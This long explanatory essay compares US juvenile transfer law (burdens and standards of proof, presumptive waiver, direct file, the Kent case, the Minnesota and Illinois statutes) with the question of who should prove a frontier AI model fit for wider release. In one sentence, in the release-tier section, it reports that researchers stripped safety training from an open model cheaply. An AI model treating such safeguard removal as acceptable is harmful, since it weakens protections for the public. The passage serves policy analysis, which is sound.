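# Who must prove fitness for lighter treatment: juvenile transfer law as a model for AI release decisions

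## What is being decided, and what does it mean to carry the burden of proof?

In the United States, a juvenile court usually handles the case of a young person accused of a crime. It has its own procedures and a stated aim of rehabilitation. Every state also has some power to prosecute young people in adult criminal court, according to the defence manual *Transfer or Waiver to Adult Court*. Lawyers call moving a case to adult court "transfer" or "waiver", the latter because the juvenile court waives (gives up) its authority over the case. When the evidence is thin or divided, the outcome can depend on which side had to prove its point.

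AI developers face a similar decision about each frontier system, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They can keep the system inside the company, open it to a few approved customers, offer it to the public, or publish it for anyone to download, with fewer restrictions at each step. Should the developer have to show that the system is fit for lighter treatment, or should a regulator have to show that it is not? Legislatures have faced the same question about teenagers. In 2019, twelve states had presumptive waiver laws, under which transfer to adult court is presumed appropriate in certain cases unless the young person proves otherwise.

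Searches in late 2026 found no published proposal that bases AI release decisions on juvenile transfer, or on juvenile justice more broadly. The nearest published work treats the AI system as a kind of person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers guardians for AI systems, like those for children. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) sketches trials for "AI persons" that have done serious harm, with a higher burden of proof because the penalty might be permanent destruction. In a release decision, the burden falls on a company or a government, and the question of who should bear it arises even if the AI model has no rights.

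### What a young defendant stands to keep

Illinois set up the first American juvenile court in Cook County in 1899, and by 1925 all but two states had followed. According to *Youth and the Juvenile Justice System* (Puzzanchera, Hockenberry and Sickmund, 2022), the founding idea was that children lack full legal capacity, so the state should act towards them somewhat as a parent would. The vocabulary still reflects some of that idea. A juvenile court "adjudicates" a young person delinquent rather than convicting them, and instead of a sentence it orders a "disposition", which is supposed to fit the individual.

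Dispositions include warnings, letters of apology, community service, probation and custody, according to *Youth Courts vs. Adult Courts*, a report from the Sentencing Project, an advocacy group that opposes trying under-18s as adults. Juvenile courts have no mandatory minimum sentences, except in Washington State. In 2019, probation was the most severe measure in 65% of the cases that ended in a finding of delinquency, and courts ordered residential placement in 27%.

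Custody also has an end date. In 34 states the juvenile court's authority can last until the 21st birthday. It ends earlier in Texas and Oklahoma, later in a few states including California and Wisconsin, and at no fixed age in four states. In a typical state, the juvenile system therefore has about four years to work with a 17-year-old. That limit explains why most transfer hearings centre on amenability, the prospect that the juvenile system can rehabilitate the young person in the time it has.

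Adult court removes the limit and brings adult sentences and a criminal conviction. In 35 states, a young person once tried as an adult must also go to adult court for any later offence, though nearly all of those laws require that the earlier trial ended in a conviction. Morris Kent was 16 when the juvenile court in Washington, D.C., transferred his case to criminal court, which sentenced him to 30 to 90 years in prison. The Supreme Court later ruled the transfer invalid because Kent had not received a proper hearing. Juvenile records can also cause lasting trouble, for instance with employers and landlords, but every state allows at least some of them to be sealed or erased.

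Juvenile court is usually the lighter treatment, but not always. The Constitution does not guarantee a jury there, so transfer to adult court can add a protection as well as a danger. In the 1960s, an Arizona juvenile court committed Gerald Gault, aged 15, to a training school until he came of age over a prank phone call, when an adult would have faced at most a $50 fine or two months in jail. The Sentencing Project prefers juvenile courts, but it openly acknowledges abuse in youth facilities and rejects the idea that juvenile court gives only a "slap on the wrist". For the serious charges that usually lead to a transfer request, though, juvenile court is much lighter because it can keep a person in custody only up to a certain age.

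The judge's decision at a transfer hearing is largely a forecast about one young person, made from incomplete evidence before anyone has proved the offence. The judge needs only probable cause to believe that the young person committed the act. The hearing must come before any trial in juvenile court, because *Breed v. Jones* (1975) held that the Constitution bars a juvenile court from trying a case first and transferring it afterwards. In 2019, judges ordered transfer in about 3,300 cases, just under 1% of those that juvenile courts formally processed. Many more young people reach adult court by routes that don't involve a judge's ruling on transfer.

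### The ladder of release tiers

A release decision is also a forecast. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places release strategies on a spectrum from closed access to fully open publication. Dividing that spectrum into five release tiers, each with its own level of access and restrictions, makes burdens of proof easier to compare.

1. Internal use. Only the developer's own staff and automated systems run the model. This is the narrowest access, but the stakes can already be high. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research itself, with little outside oversight. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European rules in 2025 dealt mainly with systems offered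 to outsiders.
2. Vetted users. The developer checks who is asking and why. Anthropic offers its Mythos 5.2 model only to approved security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model's product page. OpenAI handles its models for cybersecurity work in a similar way, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes.
3. Public access with safeguards. Anyone can use the model through the developer's service, but additional controls block or weaken its answers in dangerous areas such as weapons biology.
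4. Public access with few safeguards. The service is open to anyone and lacks those additional controls. The developer can still watch for abuse and close accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers added filters against weapons-related requests in 2025 as an extra precaution; a model offered without such filters belongs here.
5. Open weights. The developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone can download, run and alter them.

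A tier describes the terms on which people can use a model, so one model can be in two tiers at once. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to the public, and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit it in risky areas. On one scientific benchmark, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards step in. A model may be safe enough for one tier but not another, so whoever decides on a release has to assess its safety for the particular tier.

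Models can also move quickly from hosted access to published weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on the day it announced the model and published the weights eleven days later, on July 27, 2026. OpenAI had taken 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which compares the timing of five releases. Publishing the weights did not immediately let everyone run Kimi K3, since Moonshot recommends using at least 64 specialised processors.

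A developer who mistakenly moves a model to one of the lower tiers can at least stop further use, but nobody can take back a move to the top tier. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do with a hosted model: monitor its use, limit its speed, cut off a user, repair the safeguards, or withdraw it altogether. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from an open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. Testing the published model therefore reveals little about the altered versions that follow.

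### Burdens, standards and presumptions

"Burden of proof" is a loose name for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for an issue to be considered. A party that fails to do so loses before the evidence is weighed. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that has it loses if the evidence is balanced. Model rules from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts such texts, put both burdens on the prosecutor who asks for a transfer. In the draft on The ALI Adviser's *Juveniles in the Criminal Justice System* page, the prosecution must show probable cause and establish that the case meets the state's criteria for transfer.

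The same two duties can apply to a developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing expectation that developers show a system is safe enough to deploy, often through a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer that submitted no evidence would not meet the burden of production. One that submitted a serious but unconvincing safety case would meet that burden but not the burden of persuasion.

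The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. American courts mostly use three standards: more likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Changing the standard can change the result on the same facts. Samuel Winship, a 12-year-old, was accused of stealing $112 from a purse. The New York judge agreed that there was reasonable doubt but found against him because juvenile courts there then required only that the accusation be more likely true than not. In 1970 the Supreme Court required proof beyond a reasonable doubt for findings of delinquency.

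A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from specified facts unless the other side shows otherwise. Presumptions differ in strength. Some shift only the burden of production, so the other side can defeat them by bringing enough evidence to put the matter in dispute. Others also shift the burden of persuasion, so the other side must prove the presumed conclusion wrong. Some cannot be rebutted at all. Where the law treats children below a certain age as incapable of criminal intent, for example, no proof of a particular child's maturity will permit prosecution.

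The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a 16-year-old is charged with armed robbery and two psychologists testify. One expects treatment to succeed before the juvenile court's authority ends at 21, and the other expects it to fail. The judge finds them equally credible and has no other evidence. The case stays in juvenile court if the prosecutor must prove that the juvenile system cannot rehabilitate the defendant, but it moves to adult court if the defendant must prove that it can.

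The higher the standard of proof, the more often the outcome depends on who carries the burden. Suppose the judge puts the chance of successful rehabilitation at *p*. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, moving the burden changes the outcome only when *p* is exactly one half, which is rare. "Clear and convincing" has no official number, but suppose it means 75%. A prosecutor with the burden then wins only if *p* is 25% or lower, and a defendant with the burden wins only if *p* is 75% or higher. Between those figures, whichever party has the burden loses.

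The burden of proof helps determine who is harmed by wrong decisions. Faigman and Geiser, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review* about scientific evidence in court, call setting the burden "a classic mechanism for allocating the risks of making a mistake." If the prosecutor carries it, more of the errors will involve keeping young people in juvenile court when it cannot help them, whereas moving it to the defendant means more errors will involve sending young people to adult court who would have done well in the juvenile system.

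AI developers have already had to make release decisions on inconclusive evidence. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's danger thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule out that further testing would find some. A rule requiring a regulator to prove the danger would have let Anthropic release the model without extra safeguards, while a rule requiring Anthropic to disprove it would have made them compulsory. Anthropic chose to add the safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar precaution by OpenAI for two of its systems.

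Toh and Jain would make that caution a public rule. Their scheme sorts access into three tiers by purpose and capability. Until a developer demonstrates that its system is safe, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves provisionally to a more restricted tier. This places the burden of proof on the developer, although Toh and Jain do not draw on juvenile law.

### Where each decision starts

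A young defendant usually begins in juvenile court, the lighter system. In 2019, juvenile courts in 45 states and the District of Columbia had initial authority over most defendants aged 17 and under. In the other five states, the age limit was 16. Many states send some serious charges straight to adult court. Other cases stay in juvenile court unless someone, normally the prosecutor, asks to move them.

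A frontier AI system, by contrast, starts under the tightest restrictions. A newly trained model sits on the developer's own computers, and the developer chooses when to loosen those restrictions. In the United States, companies have usually been free to do so unless a particular law prevented it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls the rules that apply before release "anemic" and expects AI to be governed mostly through injury lawsuits until that changes.

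Federal policy in 2026 formally kept this default, but practice has been less consistent. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on June 2, setting up a voluntary framework for cooperation between developers and the government. The framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Ten days after the signing, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and it lifted the restriction about three weeks later, DW reported. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the still unpublished framework as a "de facto" licensing system.

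In both settings, the lighter treatment applies if nobody in government acts. But a young defendant who stays in juvenile court remains under the authority of a judge who can hear a dispute about transfer. For an AI release there is usually no such official, and the company that wants the release also decides whether it goes ahead. A state that adopts presumptive waiver reverses the burden of proof in a hearing that already exists, whereas a legislature that wanted the same rule for AI would first have to create the hearing and give someone the power to keep a model at its current stage of release until the decision.

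## Who must prove what in each form of juvenile transfer?

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kent v. United States* (1966) set the basic rules for transfer hearings. In September 1961 an intruder robbed and raped a woman in her apartment in Washington, D.C. Police matched fingerprints from the apartment to Morris Kent, who was 16 and on probation from the juvenile court. His lawyer arranged for two psychiatrists and a psychologist to examine him, then asked the court for a hearing and for access to the file its staff had kept on Kent since he was 14. The lawyer also offered to prove that Kent would be suitable for rehabilitation if treated in a hospital under the juvenile court's authority.

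The judge did not rule on any of this. He held no hearing and did not confer with Kent, his parents or his lawyer. He gave no reasons in his order sending the case to adult court and wrote only that he had made a "full investigation", which was all the local statute required.

The U.S. Supreme Court found the transfer invalid by five votes to four. Justice Abe Fortas, writing for the majority, called the transfer decision "critically important", since for Kent it could have meant the difference between five years' confinement and a death sentence. The juvenile court had to offer a hearing, which could be informal, before giving up a case. The young person had to have a lawyer who could read and challenge the staff's reports. The judge also had to give reasons specific enough for a higher court to review. The majority did not say whether Kent belonged in adult court or which side carried the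 burden of proof. State legislatures later assigned that burden in different ways.

At the end of the opinion is a list of eight factors for judges to weigh. They came from a 1959 memorandum by the local juvenile court judge, which was no longer in force by the time of the ruling. Most states with their own lists nevertheless paraphrase or borrow from it:

1. how serious the alleged offence is, and whether protecting the community requires transfer;
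2. whether the offence was aggressive, violent, premeditated or wilful;
3. whether it was against people or property, with more weight for people, especially if someone was hurt;
4. whether the evidence is strong enough for a grand jury to bring charges;
5. whether it would be better to try everyone in one court, if the young person's associates are adults;
6. the young person's sophistication and maturity, judged from home life, surroundings, emotional attitude and pattern of living;
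7. the young person's record, including earlier probation and custody;
8. the prospects for protecting the public and rehabilitating the young person with the services the juvenile court currently has.

The first five factors mostly concern the charge and the practicalities of trying it. Only the eighth directly addresses amenability to treatment, and the answer depends on the services available. A young person could therefore fail that test because the local juvenile system offers poor services.

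### Discretionary waiver

Discretionary waiver is the oldest form of transfer and the one closest to *Kent*. In some states only the prosecutor can start the process, while others let any party or the judge do so. In several, a young person or a parent can ask for adult court. The best description of the rules is still *Transfer Provisions*, a 1998 survey by the federal Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (OJJDP). At the time, every state with discretionary waiver required a hearing at which both sides could present evidence, and the prosecutor had the burden of proof. The usual standard was a preponderance of the evidence, though a few states required a higher one.

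*Rights of Passage* (Sabo, 1996) describes such a case from Arizona. The prosecution accused a 13-year-old girl of murdering a one-year-old boy she was babysitting, and she said he had fallen. All eleven members of a probation team recommended juvenile court, but the prosecutor wanted an adult trial. The judge heard from psychologists, relatives and friends before deciding.

What the prosecutor has to prove varies a good deal by state, and the burden can be light or heavy as a result. In 1997, four states asked whether the young person seemed amenable to treatment in the juvenile system, six asked whether public safety required transfer, and four asked about the public interest. Missouri and Virginia asked whether the defendant was a "proper subject" for juvenile treatment. A prosecutor might satisfy a public-interest test mainly by showing how serious the offence was. That would not be enough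 where the law requires proof that treatment is unlikely to work.

Most legislatures listed the factors and let the judge decide how to weigh them, but Michigan and Minnesota told judges to give the most weight to the seriousness of the offence and the prior record. Kentucky required at least two of its seven factors to support a transfer.

### Mandatory waiver and statutory exclusion

Under mandatory waiver, the case still begins in juvenile court, but the judge must send it to adult court if it meets the criteria in the statute. Usually the judge must confirm the defendant's age and find probable cause to believe that he or she committed a listed offence. Even strong evidence that the defendant would respond well to treatment makes no difference.

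Some states allowed very little argument even about the criteria. In Connecticut, as OJJDP described the law in 1998, a defence lawyer could not argue or file a motion against a mandatory transfer. Where the law required probable cause, the judge decided this without notice, a hearing or any participation by the defence. In Indiana and South Carolina, a judge who had confirmed certain prior records could leave probable cause to the criminal court. Many laws say that a judge "shall" transfer a case unless there are good reasons not to. OJJDP classed these as discretionary, despite the word "shall", because the judge still has to weigh those reasons.

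Statutory exclusion bypasses the juvenile court altogether. Legislatures usually do this by defining "child" to exclude, for example, a 16-year-old charged with murder. The prosecutor then files the case in criminal court, as for an adult. Neither side has to prove anything about amenability, because the legislature has already decided that question for everyone in the category.

Those categories can be narrow or very broad. According to *Trying Juveniles as Adults* (Griffin, Addie and colleagues, 2011), a federal review of the laws as of 2009, exclusion applied only to murder in Massachusetts, Minnesota and New Mexico. Mississippi excluded every felony by a 17-year-old, and Montana's list for 17-year-olds included attempted burglary and attempted drug possession.

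The Sentencing Project's *Automatically Charging Youth as Adults* (2025) objects that exclusion sends people to adult court on the basis of the initial charge alone. Relying on the charge also gives prosecutors some influence over which court hears the case, at least when the same facts could support either an excluded charge or a lesser one.

### Direct file

Under direct file, the legislature gives both juvenile and adult courts authority over certain cases, typically defined by age and offence, and explicitly lets the prosecutor alone choose between them. The prosecutor needs probable cause for the charge but does not have to prove that adult court is the right place for the defendant. Statutes usually set no standards for the choice, although some states have written guidelines. There is no hearing and no record of evidence, and Griffin and colleagues point out that defendants have no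 opportunity to test the reasons for the decision "or even to know" them. If a prosecutor sends one 16-year-old to adult court and keeps another in juvenile court on a similar charge, people outside the office may never learn why.

Supporters of transfer without a hearing can argue that it is faster. A transfer hearing takes preparation, expert witnesses and court time, and the losing side may appeal. Kent's case took four and a half years to reach a Supreme Court ruling. By then he was over 21 and the juvenile court could no longer take him back, so the justices had to send the question of the original transfer to an adult trial court. Much of that delay, though, came from litigation over the judge's refusal to hold a hearing.

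The legal argument for direct file is that choosing a court is part of charging, and charging is an executive power. Prosecutors already decide, without a hearing, whether to bring a case and which offence to allege. According to Puzzanchera and colleagues, state appellate courts have accepted this reasoning and treat the choice as exempt from judicial review and from the due process rules for transfer hearings. *Kent* is compatible with that view, because Fortas relied on a local statute that gave Kent a right to the juvenile court's "exclusive" authority. A young person has no such right where a statute gives both courts authority from the start.

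Sabo argues that only judges should decide on transfer, because a prosecutor makes an equally important choice in private and outside the adversarial process. Sabo acknowledges that courts can review the choice, but says they defer to it so heavily that reversal is unlikely. Griffin and colleagues worry that some prosecutors' offices may send whole categories of cases to adult court with little attention to the individual. Direct file would then work much like exclusion, except that no legislature would have voted to exclude those cases.

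A prosecutor's choice of court is less like a charging decision than it looks, because a trial does not test it in the same way. A defendant has a chance to defeat a wrong charge at trial, but the verdict settles what the defendant did, not whether the juvenile system could have rehabilitated them. The prosecutor is also a party to the case, and may know much less about the defendant's schooling, home and mental health than the probation staff whose reports a juvenile judge would read.

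Critics also point to racial disparities. The Sentencing Project reports that 80% of the young people Maryland charged as adults between 2009 and 2024 were Black. Hearings do not necessarily remove such disparities. Hockenberry (2023), in *Delinquency Cases Waived to Criminal Court, 2020*, found that judges were more than twice as likely to transfer Black youths as white youths in cases involving offences against people. Neither comparison accounts for differences in the seriousness of individual cases. A hearing does, however, provide a record that a higher court can examine.

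### Reverse waiver and blended sentences

Some states allow reverse waiver, in which a young person whose case starts in adult court asks a judge there to send it to juvenile court. The judge usually applies much the same factors as in a discretionary waiver hearing, but may place the burden of proof on the young person because they made the request.

That can change the outcome. Under discretionary waiver, the 16-year-old accused of armed robbery stays in juvenile court if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the prosecutor instead files directly in adult court, and the defendant has to prove that the case belongs in juvenile court, the same evidence keeps the case in adult court. Direct file followed by reverse waiver can therefore work like a presumption in favour of adult court, even in a state with no presumptive waiver law.

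In 2019, 42 states had mandatory waiver, exclusion or direct file, but only 26 of them had reverse waiver, which lets some of the young people affected petition to return to juvenile court. The available figures do not show how often these petitions succeed. *Juveniles Charged in Adult Criminal Courts, 2014* (Strong, 2025) covers cases in 23 states but groups those returned to juvenile court with dismissals, acquittals and deferred prosecutions.

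Blended sentencing concerns the punishment rather than the place of trial. In its most common juvenile form, a juvenile court tries the case and imposes both a juvenile disposition and a suspended adult sentence. A young person who completes the disposition without a new offence never serves the adult sentence, but one who fails may go to adult prison. The young person's later conduct determines which punishment applies, so the judge does not have to rely entirely on a forecast.

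A blended sentence can spare someone a transfer, but Griffin and colleagues suspect that courts may also use it on people who would never have faced one. In most states with such laws, the thresholds were lower for a blended sentence than for transfer. A judge might therefore impose a suspended adult sentence on someone who would otherwise have received only a juvenile disposition. In 2016, Kansas restricted its scheme to the most serious felonies.

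Criminal courts in some states can give a juvenile disposition to a young person they have convicted as an adult, though they must often add a suspended adult sentence. This gives the young person a last chance at juvenile treatment but does not undo the adult trial and conviction.

Under "once an adult, always an adult" laws, a young person who has been transferred once is tried as an adult in later cases, and nobody has to show again that the juvenile system cannot help. These laws usually apply even if the new offence is minor. In 2009, however, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota and Texas limited them to felonies, and California, Iowa and Oregon limited them to people aged at least 16. So a young person who narrowly lost a first transfer hearing, perhaps because the burden was on the defence, may never get another.

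### How common each form is

The table lists the rules for each form of transfer and the number of states that have it. The counts come from Hockenberry for 1999, Griffin and colleagues for 2009, and Puzzanchera and colleagues for 2019, and generally include the District of Columbia as a state. The early figure for discretionary waiver is OJJDP's, from 1997. A dash means these sources give no figure.

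| Form | Who starts it | What someone must prove about the choice of court | Hearing on fitness? | 1999 | 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary waiver | Usually the prosecutor | Prosecutor: transfer is warranted, usually by a preponderance | Yes | 46 (1997) | 45 | 46 |
| Presumptive waiver | Usually the prosecutor | Young person: transfer is not warranted | Yes | 16 | 15 | 12 |
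| Mandatory waiver | Prosecutor, by filing a qualifying case | Only that the case meets the criteria | No | At least 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Statutory exclusion | Prosecutor, by filing an excluded charge | Nothing about fitness | No | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Direct file | Prosecutor, by choosing adult court | Nothing about fitness | No | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Reverse waiver | Young person | Often the young person: juvenile court is suitable | Yes | 24 | 24 | 28 |
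| "Once an adult" | Prosecutor, by filing a new case | An earlier adult prosecution, usually with a conviction | No | – | 34 | 35 |
| Juvenile blended sentence | Juvenile court, at sentencing | Does not change the court | No transfer hearing | – | 14 | 15 |
| Criminal blended sentence | Criminal court, at sentencing | Does not change the court | No transfer hearing | 16 | 18 | 23 |

Transfer routes without a fitness hearing spread mostly in the late twentieth century. Before 1970, eight states had exclusion or mandatory waiver, and only Florida and Georgia had direct file. By 2000, 38 states had exclusion or mandatory waiver, and 15 had direct file. Legislatures passed many of these laws in response to a rise in youth violence that began in 1987 and peaked in 1994.

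Counting states understates the expansion, because a state can greatly widen a law it already has. Pennsylvania had excluded murder from juvenile court since 1933. In 1996 it added a long list of other violent offences, which did not change the national count.

States have since pulled back, though unevenly. Between 2004 and 2019, 16 states only narrowed their transfer laws, seven only widened them and seven did both. Reverse waiver and criminal blended sentencing increased the most after 1999, so several legislatures kept the direct route to adult court and added a way to soften its effects.

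In the latest count, from December 2025, The Sentencing Project found exclusion laws in 28 states and the District of Columbia, after Kentucky and Tennessee had adopted them and Oregon had ended them. Maryland has also changed its laws to send fewer young people to adult court, according to News From The States' *States split on whether juvenile justice should prioritize punishment or rehabilitation* (2026).

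### How many young people had a waiver hearing

The number of laws is a poor guide to how often prosecutors and judges use them. *Juvenile Felony Defendants in Criminal Courts* (Rainville and Smith, 2003) provides the clearest breakdown. It followed about 7,100 young people facing felony charges in the adult courts of 40 large urban counties in 1998. Judicial waiver accounted for 24% of the defendants, direct file for 35% and statutory exclusion for 42% (the total is 101% because of rounding). So roughly three-quarters reached adult court without a waiver hearing.

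Even the 24% may overstate how many juveniles had a real contest over fitness, since judicial waiver can include mandatory waiver. Some of the others may have had a reverse waiver hearing after they reached adult court. The sample is old, covers only felonies and leaves out small towns and rural areas, where the mix of transfer routes could differ.

A rougher national estimate for 2019 shows a similar pattern. Puzzanchera and colleagues estimated that about 8,900 young people were prosecuted through exclusion and direct file, compared with 3,300 cases that judges transferred. Records from 11 states supplied 4,900 of the 8,900. The researchers estimated the remaining 4,000 by applying those states' rate to 24 others that published no data.

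Another 40,800 cases went to criminal court because some states ended juvenile jurisdiction before age 18. Lawyers do not usually call these transfers, but the defendants had no hearing on their fitness for juvenile court either.

The fall in judicial waivers is easy to misread for the same reason. Judges transferred about 13,000 cases in 1994 and about 3,000 in 2020. Part of the decline reflects less youth crime, and the pandemic disrupted courts in 2020. But Hockenberry also attributes some of it to the spread of exclusion and direct file, which took cases that judges would once have heard. It is hard to establish how many, because only 13 states publicly reported all their transfers when Griffin and colleagues looked for state records in 2009.

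## How does presumptive waiver work, step by step?

Presumptive waiver keeps the hearing that exclusion and direct file remove, but the young person has to prove that the case should stay in juvenile court. The case starts there, both sides can present evidence, and a judge decides whether to transfer it to adult court.

The process usually has four steps:

1. The prosecutor asks for a transfer and shows that the case meets the trigger, meaning the statutory conditions for the presumption. In many states the prosecutor must also show probable cause to believe that the young person committed the offence.
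2. The presumption takes effect. From this point the prosecutor could win without presenting anything about the young person's maturity, treatment or future danger.
3. The young person presents evidence of fitness for juvenile court, and the prosecutor may respond.
4. The judge compares that evidence with the standard of proof. If it falls short, the judge must order the transfer.

The young person's burden normally covers only fitness. In Alaska, according to OJJDP's 1998 survey, the prosecutor had to show probable cause, even for an offence on the presumptive list, before the young person had to bring evidence of amenability.

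In 1997, laws in 30 states expressly required a finding of probable cause before any kind of waiver. The District of Columbia had a presumptive waiver law without this requirement, and OJJDP noted that judges there had to assume guilt when deciding on transfer. Probable cause is a lower standard than any of the three that courts use to decide cases, so even where it is required, a young person can face the presumption because of an accusation that later fails at trial.

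### What triggers the presumption

OJJDP sorted the triggers into three kinds, depending on whether a law relied mainly on the current offence, the young person's age or the prior record.

Alaska law presumed that a child of any age charged with certain violent felonies was "unamenable to treatment". No other state applied a presumption to children under 14. In New Hampshire, certain crimes allowed a judge to consider transferring a 13-year-old, but created a presumption in favour of transfer if the defendant had been 15 at the time. In Colorado, if a case already qualified for discretionary waiver, a sufficiently serious prior record was enough to trigger the presumption.

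The presumption can depend on whether a weapon was used rather than on the type of crime. In 2009 it covered any offence committed with a firearm in Kansas, Nevada and the District of Columbia, according to Griffin and colleagues.

These triggers rest on evidence of very different quality. A birth certificate usually settles a defendant's age, and a prior record consists of findings a court has already made. The current offence is only an accusation, so the prosecutor's choice of charge matters, as it does under exclusion laws, but here it affects who carries the burden of proof. If a witness is unsure whether a robber had a gun, the defence may have to prove fitness because the prosecutor chose to allege one. A prior record is harder to manipulate, but using it as a trigger can prolong the effects of an earlier case that the young person defended badly.

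### Minnesota: would juvenile court serve public safety?

Minnesota calls transfer "certification". *260B.125 Certification*, in the Minnesota Legislature's 2024 statutes, applies the presumption to young people who were 16 or 17 at the time of the alleged offence. The charge must be one for which the sentencing guidelines presume a prison term, or any felony committed while using a firearm. Brandishing a gun or threatening someone with it counts as use. First-degree murder charges at those ages go directly to adult court.

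Once the judge finds probable cause, the young person must prove by clear and convincing evidence that "retaining the proceeding in the juvenile court serves ..." When the presumption does not apply, the prosecutor must prove by the same standard that keeping the case in juvenile court does not serve public safety.

Moving the burden makes a large difference because the standard is high for both sides. If "clear and convincing" means 75%, as in the earlier example, moving the burden changes the result for any estimate between 25% and 75%, where most seriously contested cases probably fall.

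The judge must consider six factors:

- the seriousness of the alleged offence, including the use of a firearm and the effect on any victim;
- the young person's culpability, including any part in planning the offence;
- the prior record of delinquency;
- past willingness to take part in programmes;
- whether the juvenile system's punishment or programmes are adequate;
- the dispositions available.

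Seriousness and prior record count for more than the other four factors. This makes the presumption harder to overcome than the standard of proof alone would, because a serious charge both shifts the burden to the young person and gets extra weight when the judge decides whether he or she has met it. The list does not name age or maturity, although a defence lawyer could raise them as mitigating factors under culpability.

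The *Minnesota Rules of Juvenile Delinquency Procedure* normally require the judge to rule on probable cause within 14 days of the prosecutor's motion and to start the certification hearing within 30 days of the motion. The hearing can take place up to 90 days after the motion if there is good cause. The court can order psychological or social studies at public expense, which helps families who could not pay for an expert. The prosecutor also gets a copy of the report.

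At an ordinary certification hearing, the prosecutor "shall" offer evidence first and the defence "may" answer. At a presumptive hearing, the defence lawyer must offer evidence first and the prosecutor need not offer any. The judge can accept reliable hearsay and opinions from either side.

If a young person overcomes the presumption, the judge must still designate the case an "extended jurisdiction juvenile prosecution", Minnesota's form of blended sentencing, which adds a suspended adult sentence to the juvenile disposition. The presumption therefore disadvantages even young people who overcome it, because in a case without it the prosecutor would have to justify that designation too, by clear and convincing evidence.

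The statute also requires a judge who keeps the case in juvenile court to explain, with reference to the six factors, why doing so serves public safety. It has no matching requirement for a presumptive case that goes to adult court, though the court rules require the judge to explain why the young person did not overcome the presumption.

### Illinois: would treatment work?

The trigger in the Illinois General Assembly's *Transfer of jurisdiction* is much narrower, and it combines all three kinds. The young person must be at least 15 and face a charge of a forcible felony, a category that includes murder, robbery, burglary and arson. They must also have an earlier finding of guilt or delinquency for another forcible felony, and the new offence must have furthered an organised gang's criminal activity. The judge needs only probable cause to believe these allegations.

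In Illinois, the judge must then order the transfer unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the young person would be amenable to the programmes available through the juvenile court. Minnesota's test concerns public safety instead.

The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. Illinois judges must also consider public security and whether rehabilitation is reasonably likely before the juvenile court's authority runs out. In Minnesota, a juvenile with good prospects for treatment can still fail the public-safety test if there is too little time. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (1996) reviewed the case of K.A.P., who was 17 at the time of an alleged second-degree murder. Two residential programmes had accepted him, and the trial court agreed that they were appropriate, but it certified him because it found that they did not allow a long enough period of supervision.

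Illinois gives the defence more grounds for argument. Its factors include the young person's age, mental health, schooling, any history of abuse or neglect, and pressure from friends or family. But Illinois judges, like those in Minnesota, must give extra weight to the seriousness of the offence and the prior record. Every young person subject to the Illinois presumption faces a serious charge and allegedly has a serious record, so these two factors will usually favour adult court.

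The Illinois statute does not expressly state who must produce the evidence. In *People v. W.J.*, an Illinois court considering the 1995 version said the hearing shifts the burden of coming forward with evidence, known as the burden of production, to the young person. In effect, the young person also carries the burden of persuasion, because a judge who remains undecided cannot make the finding needed to keep the case in juvenile court.

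Judges and lawyers can lose track of which side has the burden of persuasion. In the case of a young person known as L.M., the prosecution argued to the Minnesota Court of Appeals that the trial judge had wrongly shifted that burden to the state. A finding that "nobody has shown this defendant to be beyond treatment" is appropriate only when the prosecutor has the burden, though the wording sounds neutral.

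### A case under the Minnesota rule

Suppose Leo turned 16 in January. Police say that in March he and an adult cousin robbed a shop, and that Leo pointed a handgun at the cashier. Nobody was hurt. The prosecutor files a delinquency petition and moves for certification.

At the first hearing, the judge finds probable cause based on video from the shop and the cashier's account. Leo was 16 and the charge is a felony involving a firearm, so the presumption applies. His lawyer asks for a psychological study and has a few weeks to find other witnesses.

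Leo's side goes first at the certification hearing. The psychologist expects him to respond to treatment and describes him as easily led by his cousin. A residential programme has a place for him. His only earlier offence was shoplifting, and he completed counselling afterwards. The prosecutor calls a probation officer, who thinks the programme is too lenient for an armed robbery.

The judge finds the psychologist more persuasive, but not overwhelmingly so. She weighs the use of a gun heavily against Leo and his short record in his favor, and puts the chance that keeping the case in juvenile court serves public safety at 65%. Leo has shown that he is probably right, but he has not met the 75% standard, so the judge must send him to adult court.

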